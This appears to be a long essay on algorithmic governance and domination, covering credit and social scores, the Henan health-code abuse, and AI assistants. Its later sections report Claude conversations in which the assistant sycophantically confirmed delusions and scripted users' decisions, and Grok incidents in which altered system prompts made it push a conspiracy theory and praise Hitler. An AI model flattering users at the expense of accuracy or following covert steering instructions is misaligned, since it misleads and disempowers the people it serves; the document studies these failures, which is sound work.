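Most of this already exists in separate systems. In the United States, a FICO credit score depends mainly on whether people pay their bills on time (35 percent) and how much of their available credit they have used (30 percent). FICO, an American analytics company, introduced such scores to streamline banks' decisions, but people who want a mortgage now manage their spending with the score in mind, an effect sociologists call "reactivity". A score may also depend partly on factors a person cannot control. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer noted that living in a low-rent neighbourhood can lower someone's rating with Schufa, the German credit agency.

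The Chinese county of Suining tried a fuller version of governing by score. It started each citizen on 1,000 points and took away 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, 35 for having a child without permission, and 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan. Lost points took two to five years to recover. The county sorted people into classes from A to D, gave those in class A preferential access to jobs, and scrutinised those in lower classes more closely when they sought loans or welfare. State media criticised the scheme, and the county dropped the classes.

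When Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote, China's national social credit system used blacklists rather than a score. People on the blacklists could lose access to high-speed trains and fee-paying schools.

### What one number can do

Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that whoever sets the rules for calculating the score "has the power to steer the social group represented in the database". Suppose, for example, that a million adults live in a city and each has one free hour a week. All of them would rather spend it at home than volunteer, and the payment each would need to volunteer instead is spread evenly from £0 to £10. The city then awards 2 points for an hour of volunteering, and each point takes £1 off the resident's bus fares. This is enough to persuade everyone who needed less than £2, so 200,000 people change their plans. If the city raises the award to 5 points, 500,000 do.

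The official who changed the 2 to a 5 gave no orders and does not know who those people are. People in the other half of the city still stay at home, but they now pay more than their neighbours for the same bus.

Personal data would make the steering cheaper. A flat award of 5 points costs the city £2.5 million a week. If the city's program used past behaviour to estimate how many points would persuade each person to volunteer, it could offer one resident 1 point and another 4, and recruit the same 500,000 volunteers for about half the money. Residents would find it hard to work out the rule because their offers would differ.

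Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest that people in such a system may have only the illusion of freedom, because the system continuously coordinates their choices. That claim is too strong for incentives such as bus fares. A tobacco tax also changes behaviour through incentives, and it doesn't make smokers' freedom an illusion. But a legislature has to vote for the tax, and anyone can look up the rate. A scoring rule becomes a means of domination when the people scored can't restrain whoever writes it and the score controls access to things they can't do without.

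Scoring can change people's behavior without achieving the intended result, because a program can only score what it can measure, and people soon learn to produce whatever is measured. Universities responded to published rankings by hiring "ranking managers" and changing internal rules to raise their position. Rewarding relative success makes this worse. If a city rewards the top tenth of volunteers, everyone may put in an extra hour to get ahead, and the same tenth still collects the reward. Publishing the formula makes such gaming easier, while concealing it leaves people unable to work out how to improve their scores or challenge them.

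Leaving a scoring system gets harder as more people join, an effect Cristianini and Scantamburlo call "gravitational pull". A landlord who sees scores from one applicant in ten won't hold a missing score against anyone, but when nearly all applicants supply one, the person without a score looks as if she has something to hide. At that point nobody gains by being the only one to leave, even if most people would prefer that the system did not exist.

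For this reason the two researchers think Europe is more likely to drift into such a system than to adopt one openly. They give the mild example of ORCID, a number that distinguishes academics with the same name. Many journals came to require it, and it also links academics to their citation counts, so it could grow into a scoring system that no academic can avoid.

### Machines made partly of people

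If such a system can grow without anyone deciding to build it, it may also be able to run without anyone in charge. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) argues that some social machines already do. These are systems in which software connects people through a standard interface that limits what they can do and say to one another.

One example is the ESP game, an online guessing game. The software pairs two strangers, shows both the same picture, and rewards them if they type the same word. The players can't communicate, so their best strategy is to type the most obvious description. Experiments showed that 5,000 players could accurately label more than 400 million images in a month. The players didn't need to know that the system was using their answers to build a dataset.

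Video recommendations work in a similar way. The software learns from what viewers choose to watch, and its recommendations affect what they choose next. Viewers want something good to watch, while the system optimizes for viewing time or advertising revenue. Cristianini and colleagues write that "there is no homunculus in charge", meaning no little person inside directing the whole. They compare these machines to ant colonies, which build nests although no ant has a plan of the nest.

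The argument depends on three definitions.

- An agent is any system that can choose among several actions, where something in its environment depends on the choice.
- An agent is autonomous if its own internal processes determine its choices, in a way that depends on its present and past dealings with the environment. (This has little to do with a person's autonomy, which involves beliefs and values.)
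- An autonomous agent is goal-driven if it behaves as though it chose actions for their expected results, and on average does better than chance at bringing about some outcome.

An assembly line fails the second test because it can't respond to a change without new instructions from outside. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which distributes small paid tasks to online workers, often fails too, because customers specify the tasks. A recommendation system passes because nobody specifies which video to show each viewer.

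### Goals, and owners who can change them

A "goal" here implies no wish or awareness, and even a thermostat can count as goal-driven. The word can also be applied too broadly. Cristianini and colleagues borrow a slogan from the management theorist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does", but a video site uses a great deal of electricity without that being its purpose.

A better test is to reduce an outcome and see whether the system restores it. If engineers removed a popular kind of video, a recommendation system trained to maximise viewing time would promote other videos and recover some of the lost time. If they installed more efficient chips, electricity use would fall and the system would do nothing to raise it again. In this sense, the claim that the system pursues viewing time is sound, because it predicts how the system will respond to interference. This is useful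 to a regulator who bans one harmful tactic and wants to know what the system will do next.

One objection is that such a system isn't autonomous because its owner can change what it pursues, as X's managers can by changing the weights in its feed. Cristianini and colleagues reply that an agent can be autonomous even if something outside it set its goal. American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, for example, but each eel responds to its own situation along the way. The reply holds on this narrow point, since a sales representative whose boss sets her targets still decides whom to call.

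But nobody can change an eel's destination, whereas a company can change its software's objective at any time. The eel example shows only that a system can choose its own actions under a goal it did not set. The company still has power over the software, just as a boss has power over a sales representative who makes her own decisions.

Cristianini and colleagues' stronger argument is that owners may be unable to get the result they want. Nobody has a general method for finding incentives that will make millions of participants jointly produce a chosen outcome, though economists can do it in a few cases, such as auctions. A social network's executives may sincerely want less outrage and still not know which software change would reduce it. The three researchers therefore ask whether it is reasonable to hold a company responsible for false news on a system it can't steer.

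It usually is, because a company that can't steer its system can still slow it down, restrict it or switch it off. This holds less well when thousands of firms run systems that react to one another, or when people depend on a system so much that switching it off would hurt them more than leaving it on. In those cases, the idea of control without a controller describes something real.

A machine that merely pursues viewing time isn't a new kind of master in the republican sense, because Pettit's dominator must be able to interfere on purpose, and having a goal in the way a thermostat does isn't enough for that. The machine may still harm people or weaken their autonomy, but if its owners can change it, the power people are subject to belongs to the owners. If nobody can change it, the machine is a better candidate for structural domination.

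### Red codes in Zhengzhou

On 18 April 2022, several rural banks in Henan, a province of central China, stopped customers from withdrawing their money, saying they were upgrading their systems. Tham (2022) estimated that at least $178 million was blocked, while Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported that tens of billions of yuan, or billions of dollars, were at stake. Investigators found that a shareholder in all the banks had colluded with bank employees to attract deposits illegally through online platforms. Hundreds of depositors from across China protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May and planned to return on 13 June.

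One of them was a 39-year-old technology worker from Beijing, whose life savings of about 6 million yuan ($890,000) were in one of the banks. Gan reports in *China's bank run victims planned to protest* that the man had tested negative for Covid the day before he arrived, and that the health code on his phone was green. When he scanned a code to leave Zhengzhou station, his health code turned red. Police took him to a quarantine hotel, where about 40 depositors had gathered by evening.

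The next afternoon police and officials escorted him onto a train back to Beijing. They let him skip the scanners because his code was still red and would have kept him out of the station. It is hard to believe that anyone involved thought he was infectious, since they put him on a train.

The code could stop him because China had made movement during the pandemic depend on a colour shown by a phone app. Thornton, a political scientist at Oxford, explains in *Grid Meets Web* that people used the apps through WeChat and Alipay, the two dominant phone platforms, and that the apps identified them by national identity number. The system combined users' own reports, their locations and data added by local governments. Green meant free movement, yellow a week of isolation, and red two weeks of quarantine. At stations, shops and offices, people scanned a posted venue code and showed their colour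 to whoever was checking.

Thornton calls the health code system "quasi-compulsory". No law clearly required anyone to install the app, but people who refused it lost access to most of public life. Without a green code, they could not take public transport, eat in a restaurant or travel across the country. A father in Hubei feared that his red code would keep his child out of school.

Officials in Zhengzhou were able to misuse the system without breaking into it. Local governments could also change the rules that determined the colours. In Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, engineers changed the algorithm at officials' request so that the city could mark its 8 million migrant workers as "provisionally safe" and withdraw that status fairly easily.

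### How the depositors found out

The depositors could see that their codes were red, but not where the red codes came from or what they were for. To find out more, someone shared a photograph of a Zhengzhou venue code in a chat group so that depositors elsewhere could scan it. A teacher in Jiangsu, hundreds of kilometres away, scanned the photograph and his code turned red. When he scanned it with his wife's phone, the result was green. When he called a Zhengzhou government hotline to complain, the staff blamed an error in the "Big Data" database.

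A random fault is unlikely to have affected the customers of four troubled banks in particular. Three depositors told Tham that they knew people with no money in the banks who had registered to travel to Henan and kept their green codes. According to Chang and Luo, official data showed no Covid risk areas in Zhengzhou or any other city in Henan.

News of the red codes spread on social media, where one commentator wrote of "digital shackles". Hu Xijin, the former editor of a nationalist newspaper, warned that such misuse would lose the health codes public support. On Tuesday 14 June, the day after the planned protest, some codes turned green again. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that the provincial discipline commission said it had received numerous complaints and passed them to the health commission, and that some local officials claimed to know nothing. Zhengzhou's own discipline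 inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June and announced the results on 22 June.

Officials gave red codes to 1,317 bank customers, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022). It reports that 446 of them had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou, while the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that others had sent them. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* gives the same totals, but describes the 871 as people whom the red codes prevented from travelling. Both descriptions could be true of the same people.

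The number of people affected may be higher. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) refers only to "thousands". In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, a depositor said the codes of four relatives on her household registration had also turned red, and a count of bank customers could easily leave out such relatives.

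China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the names, roles and penalties from the investigation.

| Person | Position | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of the social control department at the city's epidemic headquarters | Made the decision | Dismissal from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Made the decision | Serious party warning and demotion |
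| Chen Chong | Official responsible for health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official responsible for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a city data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

Feng, who gave the order, was also a senior official of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, so his usual work was maintaining public order. Caixin Global (2022) identifies the five people as four officials and one company executive, while other reports describe all five as officials.

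The penalties were disciplinary. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that any legal accountability would depend on further investigation. The announcement left out how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists, which the scheme required because somebody had to match depositors to the health-code database. Linking separate records about the same person is the first step of algorithmic regulation, and here it was used for a purpose that had nothing to do with health.

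In July, after the five were punished, Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* said that the cause was unknown. Several thousand depositors nevertheless protested outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank that summer, and Thornton writes that police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

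### A system with someone in charge

Cristianini and colleagues describe machines that steer people without direction from anyone inside. In Zhengzhou, by contrast, two officials directed three others to target a list of people for a purpose they all understood. They used no score or incentives, and there was no feedback, since a depositor could not turn her code green by behaving better. The algorithm mattered mainly because people trusted it. To them a red code meant infection, so guards obeyed it, bystanders would keep their distance, and the officials had a medical excuse for banning protest.

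Like the mugger in Gädeke's example, Feng had no lasting right to do what he did, since he broke the rules and his superiors dismissed him for it. But the city's power over the colours was durable. Its officials could change the rules and enter data, and residents needed the app. Residents also had little way to appeal, as Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Gan. Thornton reports that one Zhengzhou resident filed an administrative petition over being given a wrong code for three days. The officials, however, needed the red codes to work for only a day or two. The party did check Feng, after public anger and nine days after the planned protest, but the depositors could not check him in time.

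The scheme came to light partly because it was crude. It hit people who already knew one another, were already angry, and could compare phones. If officials had turned only the organisers' codes yellow, or had included some travellers with no connection to the banks, the teacher's experiment might have shown nothing. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat the known abuses of health codes as a fair sample. In November 2021, for example, the human rights lawyer Xie Yang said that his code had turned red on the morning of a flight to visit the mother of an imprisoned journalist, but his was a single case with no comparison group.

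In September 2020, Suzhou combined checkpoints with scores by testing an extension of its health-code app that gave people points for volunteering and for good behaviour in traffic. The city planned to give residents with high totals priority access to public services. Online critics asked how children and the elderly could earn points, and the city withdrew the extension after three days. Residents had no vote on the scheme, but their protests stopped it, which is better evidence of a check on officials than anything in Zhengzhou.

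Some of the infrastructure outlasted the pandemic. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi destroyed a billion records from its health code in front of an outside auditor, but Thornton found that few other places had done the same by that spring. Guangdong had introduced a "residence code" that people scan to enter libraries, museums and hospitals.

### Taking the decision away from officials

One could draw the opposite lesson from Henan, that the trouble was too little automation. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated systems can promote freedom and equality when they remove the need for human discretion in government, which they regard as a fuller realisation of the rule of law. A speed camera, for example, fines the mayor's brother even when a police officer might have let him off.

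The Henan case supports them up to a point. The province had no risk areas, so the medical rules gave no evident reason to turn the depositors' codes red, and many had arrived with green codes. They lost their freedom of movement because officials overrode the system. If nobody had been able to override it, the depositors could have walked out of the station and held their protest.

But the automation removed discretion from some people and left it with others. A guard at a station door might have let a healthy man through if the decision had been his. The health code took that decision away from him and gave it to whoever could write to the database. Five people were enough to put red codes on 1,317 phones in several provinces. To do the same by hand, the city would have needed hundreds of police officers and clerks to identify depositors in crowds, any of whom might have refused or talked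 to a journalist. (A state that relied on AI for such work would need the cooperation of even fewer people.)

A program that nobody can override is no help if the rule is bad. Suining could have deducted 35 points from every parent of an unauthorised child, without bribes or favouritism, and its citizens would still have been subject to a power they could not control. Consistent treatment makes a bad rule easier for people to recognise and oppose together, but it does not give them the means to change it.

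The argument therefore holds best for a narrow kind of system, such as a benefit calculator that applies a published formula to facts the claimant can verify, under a law her representatives can amend. It holds less well where officials supply the data, because they can exercise discretion by choosing what to enter, and it fails where somebody can make secret exceptions.

Records of who used the system would help expose secret exceptions. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that Estonia, which links many public services through one identity card, automatically logs access to personal data. If each depositor could have seen in Zhengzhou's app who had changed her code, when and on what medical grounds, hotline staff could not have blamed a database error. She would still have needed someone outside the city government with the power to restore her green code before Monday.

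## AI assistants: users who hand over their judgement

People ask AI assistants to tell them what to do, whereas nobody in Zhengzhou asked for a red code. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined monthly users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the billions by late 2025. Most of what is known about the personal decisions people bring to these assistants concerns Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and counted each user once. About 6 percent of those users wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about money. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they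 could not get or afford a professional.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to measure how often such conversations put people's judgement at risk. Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation. Sharma led the project and ran the analysis, and Anthropic supplied the data, which Claude models classified. The results don't make Anthropic look good, which is some reassurance, but outsiders can't check them because they can't read the conversations.

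### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and her own values but, short of time, let the assistant write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

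A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these outcomes. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls his prescriptions and much of what he understands about his own health, so she could disempower him, but she does so only if she acts against what he considers his best interests.

Deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority. It counts if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person would disown. Losing a skill doesn't automatically count either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go. On this account, a lost skill matters only if she needed it to see the world accurately, work out what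 she values or act on those values. The woman in the earlier example who can't tell what she wants without her advice program has lost such a skill.

The condition about beliefs covers more than most people mean by autonomy, since anyone who misreads a train timetable has an inaccurate belief. The rating instructions narrow it by excluding plain task failures, such as wrong calculations, and fiction that the user knows is fiction.

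### How a program rated 1.5 million conversations

The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from a week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user meant harm. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

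An assistant scores "none" for beliefs if, when a user with headaches fears a brain tumour, it explains that tumours are an uncommon cause and sends her to a doctor. It scores "moderate" if it agrees that a neighbour is probably spying through someone's television. In one "severe" example, an assistant spends more than forty messages supporting a user's belief that her husband is poisoning her and, without checking anything, urges her to leave.

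To test the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74 percent of them and came within one level in 96 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

A sample of 50 is also too small to establish how common rare events are. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations "severe" for beliefs. If it gave that rating wrongly in only 7 of every 1,000 conversations it read, about 770 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. The screening model made the opposite error. In a separate test, it threw out about 12 percent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.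 Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

### Rare, except in personal matters

Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives the frequency of each severe rating.

| What Opus 4.5 rated | Severe cases | What "severe" means |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
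| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 | The user's sense of self depends on the assistant |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 | The user can't function without it |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | The user treats it as a master or a god |

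Mild cases of the three kinds of potential were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Software development made up about 40 percent of conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent in those about health or about society and culture. Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for all three topics. The more vulnerable or reliant a user appeared, the more likely the conversation was to have disempowerment potential.

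Most of the distorted beliefs began with users, who would suggest, for example, that colleagues were following them or that they had a divine mission. Claude would reply with something like "CONFIRMED", and they would build on the answer. Claude seldom made up facts. The most common mechanism was sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. In cases involving value judgements, users asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. In cases involving actions, users asked for complete messages to lovers and relatives, including emojis and when to send them, and came back for the next message.

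The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. Most showed no regret. In 0.018 percent, users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, and later said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. They are probably right, but they tested this part of the classifier on only a handful of known cases, so it may also have counted people who came to no harm.

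Even low rates produce many cases when enough people use a product. The researchers give the example of a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

The number of people affected depends on how severe conversations are distributed among users, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure because they examined each conversation separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that every user has ten conversations a week. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, the average user would have 0.4 severe conversations a year. If these fell at random, about a third of all users would have at least one. If they all happened to people who had one every week, fewer than 1 user in 100 would be affected, but those people would be in serious trouble. The long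 exchanges the study describes, in which the same user returns for instruction after instruction, suggest that the cases are concentrated.

Claude's rates may not hold for other assistants either. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested 18 models on 230 invented requests for advice, looking for answers that neglected the user's goal. In the scenarios designed as traps, the failure rate ranged from zero for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37.7 percent for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The Claude study covered different faults, but this range shows how much the choice of model can matter.

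### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. It was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

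These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. In the standard method, people compare or rate answers, and a second program, the preference model, learns to predict which ones they will like. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them and makes decisions for them, it will learn to do both, even if no one at the company intends it. X's feed could learn to promote angry posts in much the same way.

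This argument has gaps. The researchers compared ratings of whole conversations and don't know how the same users would have rated more careful answers. People who write to Claude about a breakup may also be more grateful than people whose code won't run, whatever answer they get, though the pattern held within each subject area.

Sharma and colleagues therefore directly tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which an assistant could easily take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 possible replies to each. Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering. The researchers then drew random sets of replies, varying the size of the set, and selected the reply in each that the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they would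 be selected more often as the sets grew, but the rate stayed about the same. The model neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged disempowerment.

The result weakens the case that training was pushing Claude towards taking over people's decisions. The danger looks greater for a company that trains on raw thumbs-up ratings. But a neutral preference model won't correct the problem. These conversations were also artificial.

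Some of the judgements in this test are also debatable. In one conversation, a parent has just turned off the television, her three-year-old is screaming, and she asks whether to give him ten more minutes. Both replies tell her to keep to the limit. Opus 4.5 classed one as disempowering because it gave direct instructions, and the other as fine, largely because it added that she knew her child best. The preference model scored the more direct reply higher. A parent who gets a clear answer to a clear question hasn't lost any autonomy, and a company that trained its assistant to satisfy Opus 4.5 as a grader might mostly teach it to add polite disclaimers.

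In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of creative writing with AI, human raters found sycophancy nearly everywhere, but they too had trouble agreeing on when it became excessive.

### Why the rate rose in 2025

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between October 2024 and November 2025, most sharply from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, in May. The models may have contributed to the rise, but the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out.

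A change in subject matter explains only part of the rise. Users rated more conversations about relationships, mental health and other risky subjects, but the pattern also became more common within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As the models improved, for example, fewer people had broken code to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up more of the feedback even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The pattern became more common among conversations people chose to rate, but the data can't separate these possible causes or show that Claude had become more harmful.

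### Giving up judgement willingly

Anthropic stresses in its summary that Claude's users were not passively manipulated. They asked for verdicts and scripts, which Claude provided, so the company describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. If that is right, most of these cases should be classed as damage to autonomy rather than interference in the republican sense.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that giving up autonomy is a grave loss even when people do it willingly. He expects people to pass more and more decisions to AI as it improves, because deciding is tiring and the AI will often do it better. Eventually, a person who keeps her autonomy will expect to choose a worse job or partner than the AI would have chosen for her. People who defer to the AI also get less practice at deciding, which gives them another reason to defer. In Krook's account, this can happen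 even if the AI is neither hostile nor badly designed.

Krook compares the result to slavery and conservatorship. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy, and he replies that no comfort could make up for their lost freedom. In a conservatorship, a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers unable to make them.

Neither comparison fits people who ask for advice. Slaveholders and courts impose their authority on people who can't simply leave, whereas a user can close the app and ignore its advice. Krook's claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy is also too strong if it applies to every decision. Someone who lets an assistant plan her meals has given up a little control and may be glad of it. His argument is more convincing about habit, because a person who makes many small, sensible choices to ask could become unable to manage without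 asking, which she never chose.

However, delegation can be a way of exercising autonomy. Krook himself relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that free people act on the desires they want to have. A father who wants to be patient with his daughter, and knows that he writes badly when he is angry, may come closer to acting on that desire by asking an assistant to soften his message. Handing his tax return to a program gives him a free evening to spend with her. His autonomy depends on whether he still sets the aim, can tell when the result is wrong, and could take the task back.

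There is some evidence that most people keep control in this sense. In a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026, outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude conversations, and the company had no say over their findings beyond checks on accuracy, privacy, confidential information and misuse. A Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. In nearly three quarters, though, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. How much of the output they understood varied. The researchers saw only totals and categories, which Claude had assigned, and this made the pilot less independent. It also measured something different from the disempowerment study, so it doesn't replicate that study.

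The reply works less well for the most dependent users. In one group of conversations, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and one said, "my brain cannot hold structure alone". About a quarter of the moderately or severely reliant users had no working support from other people. Most of the others had some support, but with gaps that Claude filled. Users in this position depend on the assistant in Emerson's sense. Some users were already distressed about message limits, which the company sets.

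Lost autonomy can turn into domination when a user depends on an assistant. Anthropic can cut those limits, raise the price or replace the model, and a user who can't get through the day without the assistant has no way to stop the company. An occasional user is subject to the same decisions but has much less to lose. A company could also steer its assistant's answers on purpose, but its power over dependent users doesn't require that.

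### What happens when people take the advice

Experiments can show more about cause and effect than transcripts can, and Sharma and colleagues summarise several from 2025. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed real personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became less willing to make peace with the other person. Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, each with colleagues, ran longer randomised trials of AI use and found no discernible lasting benefit to users' psychological or social wellbeing. The title of Luettgau's paper states that people "readily follow" personal advice from AI. None of this establishes that people lose the ability to decide for themselves. Testing that would require taking the assistant away after months of use and measuring how well people managed without it.

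*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for studying people over time. A program that can only talk affects the world through its user, and its influence grows as she stops checking what it says. Suppose she checks nine answers in ten during her first week and one in ten a year later. If the program makes mistakes at the same rate throughout, nine times as many go unchecked. A safety test before release that looked at single answers would not detect this, because the change is in the user. Good advice makes the problem worse because it gives her a reason to stop checking.

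Developers have so far concentrated on sycophancy. In the spring 2026 sample, Anthropic found it in 9 percent of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users argued with it (18 percent against 9). The company wrote artificial conversations about relationships based on the ways people push back, and trained new models on them.

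Anthropic then gave the new models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with Claude's side presented as if the new models had written it. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, as graded by another Claude model. Anthropic doesn't claim that the training data caused the improvement, because many things change from one model to the next.

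Less sycophancy should help the user who thinks her colleagues are following her, because Claude repeats her opinion back to her with added authority. It does much less for the user who can't send a text without a script. She needs to rely on her own judgement more often, and if Claude flatters less and advises better, she has more reason to rely on it. Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends teaching users to notice when they are ceding judgement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares an existing set of lessons on using AI with the problems that Sharma and colleagues identified. The lessons match the three kinds of distortion fairly well, but offer little on attachment and reliance, where users probably need the most help.

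Anthropic also suggests safeguards that track a user's behaviour over time, since its current ones mostly assess single exchanges. Such a system could detect when someone had started asking the assistant for permission to eat. It would also give the company a record of which users were least able to question what the assistant told them.

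## AI assistants: steering that users cannot see

Someone asks an AI assistant which of two pairs of running shoes to buy, and it recommends the more expensive pair. That may be good advice, but somebody else could also have arranged the recommendation, and the user would see the same words. People usually know when they are relying on an assistant's judgement, but they can't tell who else has influenced its answers.

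### Where someone could tilt an answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of writing. The developer chooses the collection but wrote very little of it, so a shoe company may also influence the model by filling the web with praise for its products. The developer also trains the model on the preferences of raters and decides what they should reward, so it could teach the model to name famous brands.

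In every conversation, the model also receives standing instructions, often called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The developer writes them, and a business that builds its own service on the model can add more. They might require the model to be brief, avoid legal advice or recommend the business's own brand. Changing them takes minutes and requires no new training.

If the question calls for recent information, the assistant searches the web and draws on the pages it finds. A search company ranks those pages, and their owners decide what is on them. The company that runs the assistant can also sell advertisers a place in or beside the answer.

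The user controls her question and perhaps a few settings. She may see links to the pages the assistant found and labels on adverts, but she normally doesn't see the assistant's training or its standing instructions. One employee with the right access can change those instructions for every user at once.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X. On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, and its reply brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok kept returning to the subject for a few hours.

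xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI did not name the person or explain exactly what had changed. When users asked Grok, it claimed that its instructions told it to accept the theory "as real" and to mention it even in reply to unrelated questions. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable witness, since language models often make things up.

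The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

A worse failure followed an update on the night of 7 July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also insulted Turkey's president, and a Turkish court restricted access to its posts, according to eWeek. xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post", Dataconomy reported. A chatbot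 that follows the second instruction will reply to an extremist post in the same tone.

xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. But it had already promised in May to publish its prompts, and by its own account the old instructions entered through another part of the software. Publication helps only if it covers everything the model receives.

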